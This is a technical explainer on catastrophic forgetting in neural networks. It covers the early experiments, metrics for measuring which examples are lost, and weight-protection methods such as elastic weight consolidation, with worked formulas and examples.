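# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: the standard explanations and why they fail to predict which individual examples are lost

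## What is catastrophic forgetting?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the sharp loss of earlier abilities that often follows when a neural network trains on new data without the old data. For example, a network that can tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1, and then trains only on 2s and 3s, may soon label every 0 a 2 or a 3. Psychologists described the effect in 1989 in small networks that did sums, and researchers still measure versions of it in language models with tens of billions of parameters. Catastrophic forgetting is a central obstacle to continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks or data sets instead of on all of them together. A task is a set of examples with one purpose, such as telling 0s from 1s.

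### How a network learns

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. The network stores everything it learns in these weights and keeps no separate record of the examples it was trained on.

Training changes the weights in small steps. The training program feeds in an example with a known answer and computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the output gets further from that answer. It then computes the *gradient*, a list with one entry per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. (Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working this out.) *Gradient descent* moves every weight a little way against its entry. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$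 for the loss on the current examples and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate, the rule is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

The loss in this formula covers only the examples now in training. If the old examples are absent, no term in the update rule constrains the network's outputs on them, and a step that lowers the loss on the new data may raise, lower or not change the loss on an old example.

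A network that sorts inputs into classes ends in one raw score per class, the *logit*, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. To get a loss, the program usually converts the logits $z_j$ into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y.$$

Language models work the same way, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The *margin* is the correct answer's logit minus the largest other logit, $m = z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j$, so a positive margin means the model's answer is right.

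Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 4.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "horse". The margin is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.50. Training on other pictures shifts the three logits to 3.6, 3.8 and 1.0. The margin is now −0.2 and the prediction is "dog", although the loss rises only to about 0.83. A picture that began with a margin of 5 would still be classified correctly after the same shift.

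### The discovery

Researchers knew early on that new training would disturb old knowledge, but some expected the damage to be small. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight changes made for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) recount in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*.

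*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9) until it had thoroughly learned them, then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the second set, to 1% by the tenth trial, and to zero by the fifteenth. The network's performance dropped sharply in the first of these trials even on 2+1 and 1+2, which belong to both sets.

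McCloskey and Cohen judged this forgetting catastrophic by comparing it with human forgetting. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance) and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. They forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it after they had mastered the second. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on an equivalent task, with an extra input to indicate which list each question came from. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got anything on the second list right.

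When McCloskey and Cohen trained the same kind of network on both lists together, it learned both, so the forgetting was not due to a lack of capacity. They also changed the number of units and the learning rate, trained for longer on the first list, and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the interference satisfactorily.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result from memory research ("connectionist" was then the term for neural-network models of the mind). He trained networks on items one after another, as people study them in recognition experiments, and the networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. With more learning, their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also declined or went up and down, whereas people's improves. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one with a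 memory learned in advance, but none solved these problems.

Both studies showed that the cancelling-out Hinton had hoped for could fail completely. But they used small networks and rather artificial material, and they did not establish that every network must forget this badly. French lists experiments from the following years in which the loss was milder or the network relearned the lost items very quickly.

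### Stability and plasticity

French describes catastrophic forgetting as the extreme form of a problem that any memory faces, the *stability-plasticity dilemma*. A learning system needs plasticity to take in new material and stability to keep what it already has, but increasing one tends to reduce the other. For example, freezing all the weights would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning.

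*The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) places catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and the opposite failure, "entrenchment", at the other. In simulations of word learning, a network can end up making fewer errors on items it sees early than on items it sees late, even when both get the same total number of exposures. The weights have already adapted to the early items, which makes the late ones harder to learn.

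The dilemma is hard to escape because, as French argues, forgetting and generalisation have the same cause. A network can generalise to a new example because it uses the same weights for many examples, but this sharing also means that every new update can change how it handles old ones. Several early remedies reduced the overlap between the network's internal patterns for different items. This reduced forgetting, but in some cases it also made generalisation to new items worse.

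### Three settings, and a fourth

How much a network forgets depends heavily on what it must do at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) sorted the usual experiments into three settings.

In *task-incremental* learning, the network is always given the identity of the current task. In *domain-incremental* learning, the kind of problem stays the same but the circumstances change, such as from driving in sunshine to driving in rain, and the network is given no label for the circumstances. In *class-incremental* learning, the list of possible answers keeps growing. A network trained first on cats and dogs, and later on cows and horses, must also tell a cat from a cow, although no stage of training included both.

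To compare the settings, van de Ven and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits. They trained one network on the pairs in sequence and another on all the digits at once, then tested both on all five pairs. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

| Setting | What the network must say about a test image | Accuracy after sequential training | Accuracy after joint training |
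|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Which digit of a known pair it shows | 84% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Whether it shows the first or second digit of its pair, with the pair unknown | 60% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits it shows | 20% | 98.2% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first two settings and 10% in the third. The class-incremental score of 20% is what a network would get if it classified every image of the last pair correctly and every image of the other four pairs incorrectly.

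*Replay*, perhaps the most widely used remedy, mixes some stored old examples into the new training data, so the loss covers both. Van de Ven and colleagues raised the class-incremental score from 20% to 89% by storing 100 of the roughly 6,000 images of each digit.

Much current work concerns a fourth setting, fine-tuning a pretrained language model. Developers pretrain the model on a vast, general body of text, then train it further on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose such as legal work. This setting matches none of the other three exactly. The possible outputs stay the same throughout, as in domain-incremental learning, but the wording of a prompt often reveals the task.

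An early result suggested that pretraining might prevent the problem. French reports that McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared if a network was first trained on random samples from a domain with strong regularities. New items then resembled what the network already knew, so learning them did little damage.

Large language models have had far more pretraining than that, and they still forget, though less uniformly than the adding network did. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on legal and medical material. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on a standard test of factual knowledge and 0.7% on one of following instructions, but its multilingual robustness dropped by 16.4%. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting, including changes in how wordy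 a model is, so their results cover more than right answers that became wrong.

Some methods protect a model's existing abilities by reducing the influence of the tokens on which its loss is highest. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out that these may be the tokens that carry the new names, facts or grammar. On such material, the methods hurt learning of the new task without reliably reducing forgetting. Replay also remains in use. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, an openly released language model, on a dataset that included some of its original training data and examples generated by the unmodified model.

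### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network trained for long enough on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new. This problem, called *loss of plasticity*, is separate from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on old examples.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a network can become worse at learning new tasks. They trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. They tested it only on the task it had just learned, so forgetting could not affect the score. It got up to 88% correct on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

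In a second experiment, the researchers added classes five at a time and kept all the old classes in the training data, again to rule out forgetting as a cause. Once it had reached 100 classes, the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same images.

### Which examples go?

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 old questions correctly, and after an engineer trains it on something new, it answers only 60 correctly. At least 20 answers have gone from right to wrong, and more than 20 if the training also corrected some wrong answers. An explanation may account well for the size of the drop without helping to identify which answers were lost, or why those and not others. Researchers at a 1993 workshop, summarised in *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, were already discussing how far they could predict forgetting as well as prevent it.

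Knowing which examples a network will forget would help with replay, because the store of old examples is usually limited. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues note how much research has gone into choosing what to store. They cite a suggestion from cognitive science that a network may need to replay only the old items that resemble the new ones, because unrelated items should hardly interfere with each other. If this prediction about individual examples is wrong, the store fills up with items the network would have remembered without replay.

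The other reason is that models already in use need to be updated. When developers have substantial new data, they commonly discard the old network and train another from scratch on everything, which for a large language model may cost millions of dollars, according to Dohare and colleagues. Updating the existing model on the new data alone would be far cheaper, but it could change answers that users depend on. A pharmacist who got a correct reply about a drug interaction last month may get a wrong one after the update, and a steady average score would not reveal the error. To prevent such errors, an engineer would have to know in advance which of the model's correct answers the update is likely to make wrong.

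## How is forgetting measured, and what do the averages leave out?

Most published figures for forgetting come from a table of test accuracies. Researchers train a network on one task after another and, after each task, test it on examples kept out of training. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) arrange these accuracies in a matrix $R$, where $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

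| Just trained on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.80 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The simplest summary is the average of the last row, 0.76, but it does not show whether the network forgot anything. As van de Ven and colleagues point out, a model with 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with the opposite scores, although the former forgot the first task and the latter never learned the second.

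*Backward transfer* compares each task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the network learned it. With $T$ tasks,

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right).$$

Performance on task 1 fell from 0.80 to 0.60 and on task 2 from 0.90 to 0.80, so the backward transfer is (−0.20 − 0.10)/2 = −0.15. A positive value would mean later training had improved performance on the old tasks.

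The *forgetting measure* of Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, starts from the best earlier accuracy instead:

$$f_j = \max_{l<T} R_{l,j} - R_{T,j}.$$

The network's forgetting is the average of $f_j$ over the old tasks. Accuracy on task 1 peaked at 0.85, after the network had trained on task 2, so forgetting on task 1 is 0.25. Forgetting on task 2 is 0.10, and the average is 0.175. Backward transfer does not count the temporary improvement on task 1.

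Papers don't always define the same metric name in the same way. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines *backward transfer* as the average of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted. The same table scores +0.75 under that definition.

These scores reveal forgetting that the final average hides. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, the network finished with an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. The final average was only 0.10 lower, but the network had first learned the tasks to an accuracy of roughly 0.8, rather than 0.6, and then forgot far more.

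### Losses and gains

Backward transfer and the forgetting measure are both differences between averages, and an average can fall by 20 points in many ways. The two models below both match the earlier example, in which correct answers to 100 old questions fell from 80 to 60.

| Answer before → after the update | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 60 | 45 |
| Right → wrong | 20 | 35 |
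| Wrong → right | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong → wrong | 20 | 5 |

Both models have a backward transfer of −0.20, but model A lost a quarter of its correct answers, while model B lost 44% and partly offset that loss by correcting answers it had previously got wrong. A model with the same two accuracies could lose as many as 40 correct answers, because it would start with 20 wrong answers and could therefore gain at most 20.

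Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the two kinds of change separately. If $a_i$ is 1 when the model gets question $i$ right and 0 when it gets it wrong, then over $N$ questions

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\; a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}.$$

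$F$ is the share of questions lost and $G$ the share gained, so the drop in accuracy is $F - G$. Harmon and colleagues call $G$ "backward transfer", a term that also has other meanings. They compared nearly 30 language models with the versions they were trained from. Training base models to reason step by step produced large gains in mathematics and logic, while the losses were concentrated in questions about culture and general knowledge.

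Average accuracy can hide losses almost completely when a model gains about as many correct answers as it loses. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, then tested it on four unrelated tasks with 512 questions each. On average, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong, or about 18 per task, and 3.61% went from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.05 percentage points.

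Gains and losses can nearly cancel even though a model with mostly right answers has more to lose than to gain. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) offers an explanation based on models compressed by storing their weights less precisely. Wrong answers had a smaller lead over the next option than right ones, so compression changed a larger share of them. When wrong answers changed, they also became correct somewhat more often than a random choice would. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the same explanation may hold when it is mild. It would not explain severe forgetting, where losses far exceed gains.

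### Forgetting without a change of task

Even separate counts of losses and gains record only whether answers are right, so they don't change if the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.95 to 0.55. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of forgetting that doesn't depend on tasks or on whether answers are right.

Suppose a network trains on labels drawn at random from its own predicted probabilities. These labels give the network no new information, so training on them should leave its predictions unchanged on average. If the average prediction changes, the update has destroyed information. Sanati and colleagues call a learner *self-consistent* if its average prediction does not change under such training, and define forgetting as a failure of self-consistency.

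To measure this at some point $t$ in training, they make many copies of the network. Each copy receives inputs from held-out data, draws labels from its own probabilities and trains on them for $k$ steps with the usual update rule. They then average the copies' predictions, $q_k^*$, and compare the result with the original predictions, $q$. The gap is the network's *propensity to forget*,

$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\left(q \,\|\, q_k^*\right),$$

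where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if they are identical.

Averaging over many copies of a network separates forgetting from ordinary learning. Suppose a network gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog, and 1,000 copies each train on a label drawn from those probabilities. About 700 will train on "cat" and 300 on "dog". The copies' predictions will diverge, but if the learner is self-consistent, their average probability for "cat" will stay at 70%.

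Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities exactly as the laws of probability require, has this property. Suppose a coin has either an 80% or a 20% chance of landing heads, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The forecast for the first toss is 50% heads. After a head, the forecast for the next toss rises to 68%, and after a tail it falls to 32%. Each outcome had a 50% chance, so the average forecast is still 50%. Sanati and colleagues prove the general result for exact Bayesian learners, but gradient descent has no such guarantee.

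In experiments, the propensity to forget was above zero in every kind of deep learning tested. It jumped sharply when the classes changed for a small network learning to classify points in two interlocking crescents. But networks trained on one unchanging dataset also forgot, by amounts that varied during training.

Networks that forgot less did not always learn better. On a curve-fitting task, forgetting rose with momentum (how much each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones), but the network learned most efficiently at a fairly high momentum of 0.9. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the two networks designed for images forgot more than two simpler ones but were more accurate. In a network learning to balance a pole by trial and error, though, forgetting rose and fell with the training error.

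This is a broader notion than catastrophic forgetting. The copies never see the real new data, so $\Gamma_k$ measures how much the update rule would change the current predictions if there were nothing new to learn, not what a particular round of training did to old answers. Drifting away from a wrong prediction counts as much as drifting away from a right one, and a learner that never updates gets the best score, zero. Most of the experiments used very small networks. The main limitation for studying which answers disappear is that the published values pool the held-out inputs, so they can rank moments in training or types of network, but not individual examples.

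### Measures for a single example

The simplest per-example measure is the *forgetting event*, which occurs when a network classifies an example correctly at one step of training and incorrectly at the next. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues defined it in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018). Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so they compared results only between the successive times an example came up in training, which makes their counts lower bounds.

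For language models, the equivalent is a drop in *exact match*, a score of 1 if the model's output is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Ordinary text has no single right answer, and there researchers use *log perplexity*, the average loss per token. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}).$$

The rise in this number after training on new data measures how much of that text the model has forgotten. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (Jin and Ren, 2024) uses both measures to fill an association matrix, with a row for each new task and a column for each old example.

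Counting flips and measuring the rise in loss can lead to opposite conclusions about which example was forgotten. If the probability of the correct answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the loss rises by 0.50, but the answer is still right. If the probability on another question falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the loss rises by only 0.04, but the answer is now wrong. A count of flips would miss the larger change, and a ranking by rise in loss would place the lost answer below the one that is still right.

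*What Will My Model Forget?* (Jin and Ren, 2024) reports a case in which correcting a model's answer to a question about research methods changed its answer to an old example. The old example asked whether two questions about losing weight quickly were duplicates. Before the correction, the logit for the correct answer, "duplicates", was 0.07 higher than the logit for "not". Afterward it was 0.07 lower. Exact match records this as a complete loss, the same as if the model had become certain of the wrong answer.

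Answers with such a small lead can also change for reasons unrelated to the new data. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that image classifiers trained several times in the same way disagreed about individual pictures, including some they had classified correctly. Those differences came from randomness in training. A language model that picks its words partly at random, as the models in Harmon and colleagues' tests did, can even give two different answers to the same question with no training in between.

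One remedy is to measure this background first. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland, who study compressed models, count only the flips beyond those that come from just restarting the software or changing the batch of inputs. Discarding every example with a small margin would be cruder, because it could also remove answers that were lost because of the new data. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that updates sometimes overturn confident answers too.

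On multiple-choice tests, some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate their number by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. Take model A again, with four options per question. Its 20 wrong answers imply about 20/3, or 6.7, lucky right ones, since three guesses in four fail. After the update the model gets 40% of all questions wrong, so about 2.7 of the lucky answers should turn wrong:

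$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\left(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\right) = \frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.40 \approx 0.027,$$

where $\bar a$ is the accuracy. The corrected loss is 17.3 questions instead of 20. This may correct too little, because a model that is still guessing at those 6.7 questions would get three quarters of them wrong, or 5. In either case the correction reduces the total without identifying which losses were luck.

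A model can also appear to have forgotten something when only the form of its answer has changed. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained heavily on code answered with a number when the test expected the letter of an option. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a model seemed to lose common sense after it was trained to reason in Greek, and traces the apparent loss to the format of its answers. The surest way to catch this is to read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong.

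### Do two runs lose the same examples?

Much of the evidence on individual examples comes from comparing two lists of forgotten examples, either from two training runs or from a forecast and the actual outcome. The *Jaccard overlap* of two lists is the number of examples on both divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with no examples in common.

Two runs can lose some of the same examples by chance. Suppose both start from the same 80 correct answers and each loses 20 at random. Each example lost in the first run has a 20/80 chance of being lost in the second, so the runs share 5 losses on average. With 5 shared losses, the runs lose 20 + 20 − 5 = 35 different examples between them, and the Jaccard overlap is 5/35, or about 0.14. They would share 9 or more losses by chance only about 2% of the time.

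This baseline rises with the amount of forgetting. If each run loses 60 of the 80 questions, they share 45 by chance and the overlap is 45/75, or 0.6. The baseline also rises if the lists include questions that were wrong from the start. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) compares models by the overlap between all the questions they get wrong. In the example with 20 losses each, that would add the 20 initially wrong questions to both lists, so even with random losses the runs would share 25 of 55, an overlap of 0.45.

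An overlap well above the baseline shows that the losses are not random, but it does not identify the cause. The network may lose the same weakly held answers whatever new data it is trained on, or the two runs may have damaged the same part of the network.

When researchers measure forgetting by the rise in loss instead of by flips, they compare runs using a *rank correlation*. This compares the order of the examples from most to least forgotten, and ranges from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). Each example must be matched with itself across runs. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) corrects an earlier version that matched images by their position in the training list, although the runs used different subsets of the images in different orders. The correlations were between 0.002 and 0.137, which the researchers took as evidence that which images were forgotten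 was not reproducible. Matching the images by file name raised the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.53.

Researchers usually score forecasts of losses with the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of forecast losses that happened) and recall (the share of actual losses that were forecast). Naming 20 of the 80 answers at random would get about 5 right, for a precision, recall and F1 of 0.25. Losses are much rarer in most studies of language models, so random guessing scores lower. In one of Jin and Ren's experiments it would score 0.064, so an F1 of 0.25 would be about four times the chance score.

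## Is forgetting caused by overwriting shared weights?

A network can lose an old ability only if its weights change, so in that sense overwriting must cause forgetting. The weight-overlap account adds two claims that could be false. The first is that forgetting is worse the more the old and new data rely on the same weights. The second is that protecting the weights that matter most for the old data will prevent most of the forgetting.

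### Activation overlap

Most neural networks use *distributed representations*, in which each input produces a pattern of activity over many hidden units (those between input and output) and each unit takes part in the patterns of many inputs. French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, argued that catastrophic forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between these representations. French contrasted them with a look-up table, which stores each item separately. A table can take in new items without disturbing the old ones, but it cannot generalise.

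A small case shows why. Suppose an output unit adds up the activities $a_j$ of the hidden units, each multiplied by a weight: $f(x) = \sum_j w_j a_j(x)$. A gradient step on a new input $x'$ changes each $w_j$ by $-\eta\, e\, a_j(x')$, where $e$ is the rate at which the loss on $x'$ rises with the output. The output for an old input $x$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta\, e \sum_j a_j(x)\, a_j(x').$$

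The sum is large if the same units are active for both inputs and zero if no unit is active for both.

French measured this with a slightly different quantity, the *activation overlap*, which is the smaller of each hidden unit's activities on two inputs, averaged over the units. If one input produces the activities (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and another produces (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3, and most of it comes from the third unit.

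His remedy, *activation sharpening*, makes each input's pattern more concentrated. At every training step the program picks the $k$ most active hidden units and raises their activity $A$ to $A + \alpha(1-A)$, while lowering every other unit's activity to $A - \alpha A$. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 1$, the pattern (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) becomes (0.68, 0.4, 0.4, 0.32). The program then adjusts the weights into the hidden layer so that the input produces a pattern closer to the sharpened one. After many repetitions, one or two units respond strongly to each input and the rest barely respond, so two inputs are less likely to share an active unit.

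French tested this on a network with eight hidden units. The network learned eleven associations, then a twelfth, and he measured how long it took to relearn one of the original eleven. After ordinary training, relearning took 330 cycles on average. Sharpening one unit reduced this to 81 cycles and sharpening two reduced it to 53, but sharpening three raised it to 175 and sharpening four to 326, about the same as with no sharpening. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units, $k$, that gives more combinations of active units than there are inputs. Eight units have only 8 combinations of one but 28 of two, so for eleven or twelve associations the rule gives $k = 2$, the best value in the experiment.

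Forgetting in these networks rose and fell with overlap, as the account predicts. But the experiment measured relearning time, not whether the network still gave the old answer, and French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise. Researchers soon looked for representations that were spread over many units and still well separated. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes French's later technique, prototype biasing, which produced such representations by pushing each new item's hidden pattern towards a prototype learned by a separate network.

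### Elastic weight consolidation

The modern approach based on this account limits how far each weight can move instead of modifying the representations. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to the old task.

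They derived the method from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network has finished training on task A, ending at weights $\theta^*$, and must now learn task B without A's data. Given both data sets, the log probability of a setting of the weights is

$$\log p(\theta \mid A, B) = \log p(B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid A) - \log p(B).$$

The first term is minus the loss on B, which the training program can compute, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything the network needs to retain about task A is in the middle term. Computing that term exactly is infeasible, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated $p(\theta \mid A)$ by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*$. This amounts to replacing the old loss with a bowl:

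$$-\log p(\theta \mid A) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)(\theta_j - \theta^*_j).$$

$H_{ij}$ is the curvature of the old loss, meaning how fast its slope along weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ moves. There is no term for the slope itself, because the slope is zero at the bottom of the bowl. A network with a million weights has a trillion such entries. EWC keeps only the million with $i = j$ and estimates them with a quantity called the *Fisher information*, $F_i$. The new training loss is then

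$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2,$$

where the experimenter chooses $\lambda$ to balance old against new. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a weight by 0.5 costs 1.25 if its $F_i$ is 10, but only 0.0125 if its $F_i$ is 0.1.

The Fisher information measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to a small change in one weight. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, sets out the definition:

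$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old data}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta = \theta^*}\right)^2\right].$$

For one old input, the program takes each possible answer $y$, finds how fast its log probability changes with weight $i$, and squares the result. It averages these squares over the answers, weighted by the network's own probabilities, and then over the old inputs. The old loss is a sum over the old examples, so its curvature combines theirs in the same way. Averaging also lets the program discard the old data and store just two numbers per weight, $F_i$ and $\theta^*_i$, but a weight that is vital to only a few old examples may get a low $F_i$.

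Each simplification introduces error. The bowl describes the old loss only near $\theta^*$, and *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* warns of "weight cliffs", where even a small move destroys earlier learning. Ignoring the entries with $i \neq j$ treats the weights as if they acted separately. Suppose the old loss is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - c)^2$ and the network is at its minimum. Raising one weight by $\delta$ and lowering the other by $\delta$ leaves the loss unchanged, yet the separate penalties add up to $2\delta^2$. Raising both by $\delta$ gives the same total penalty, but the loss rises by $4\delta^2$.

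Most programs simplify further. Many use only the correct answer for each old input instead of averaging over all possible answers, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Popular software libraries also add the gradients of a batch of examples before squaring. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1 on a weight, the sum is zero and the weight looks unimportant, although each example is sensitive to it. Van de Ven thinks this cruder version is probably the most common in the literature.

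### Early results with EWC

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks made from handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels of all its images in the same way, but differently from the other tasks, so the network had to learn to recognize the digits anew. Ordinary training on a second task quickly destroyed performance on the first. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of the first task but left the network too rigid to learn the second. With EWC, the network learned the second task while retaining the first.

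In a harder test, agents trained on ten Atari games in sequence. Without EWC, their total score stayed below 1, on a scale where 10 meant at least human level in every game. With EWC, they learned several games but did not match ten networks trained separately.

In one check, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher scores hurt the agent's play less than noise spread evenly over all of them, which supports the scores as a rough guide. But noise confined to weights that the Fisher estimate treated as irrelevant did as much damage as noise concentrated on low-scoring weights, when it should have done none. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

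Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the digit result in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC again greatly reduced forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, but it slightly impaired new learning.

EWC also works well when the network is given the task's identity. Van de Ven compared ways of computing the Fisher information in this task-incremental setting, with a separate output layer for each of five two-class tasks. He ran every version 30 times and chose the best $\lambda$ for each.

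| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% | 69.5% |
| EWC, exact Fisher | 99.1% | 84.9% |
| EWC, empirical Fisher | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| EWC, gradients summed over batches | 99.1% | 83.4% |

The shortcuts did little harm here, but the best $\lambda$ for the batched version on digits was orders of magnitude larger than for the exact one. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from another paper may therefore use a penalty that has almost no effect, and publish a poor score for EWC.

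### Two other importance scores

Other methods use the same spring penalty but score the weights differently. *Synaptic intelligence*, which Zenke and colleagues proposed in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017), scores them during training instead of afterwards. At each step, it multiplies a weight's change by minus its gradient to estimate how much that change lowered the loss. It adds up these estimates over the task and divides the sum by the square of the weight's net change, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that each connection can compute this score from local information, which makes the method interesting as a model of the brain.

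*Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) presents a method that scores each weight by how much a small change in it alters the size of the network's output, averaged over a set of inputs. The method doesn't use the loss, so the inputs need no labels, and an engineer can apply it to a trained network using whatever data are available.

The scores used by the three methods are all related to the Fisher information, according to an analysis by Benzing cited in *Affect and Effect* (Peire, Li and Schuller, 2026).

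### Which layers change

If overwriting causes forgetting, researchers should be able to locate the weights responsible. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained three kinds of image network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They measured how similar each layer's activity patterns were before and after the second task. The patterns hardly changed in layers near the input but changed a great deal in layers near the output.

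They then froze the lowest layers during the second task, and the network learned it nearly as well as when all layers could change. After the second task, they reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first. Resetting the highest layers (not counting the output layer) recovered much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers recovered far less. This is stronger evidence than the similarity scores because it shows that undoing particular weight changes reverses much of the forgetting.

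Both EWC and replay reduced the change in the deeper layers, and stronger protection reduced it more. But Ramasesh and colleagues also give an example in which these layers can change by any amount without causing forgetting, because the method keeps the weight changes at right angles to the directions the old task uses.

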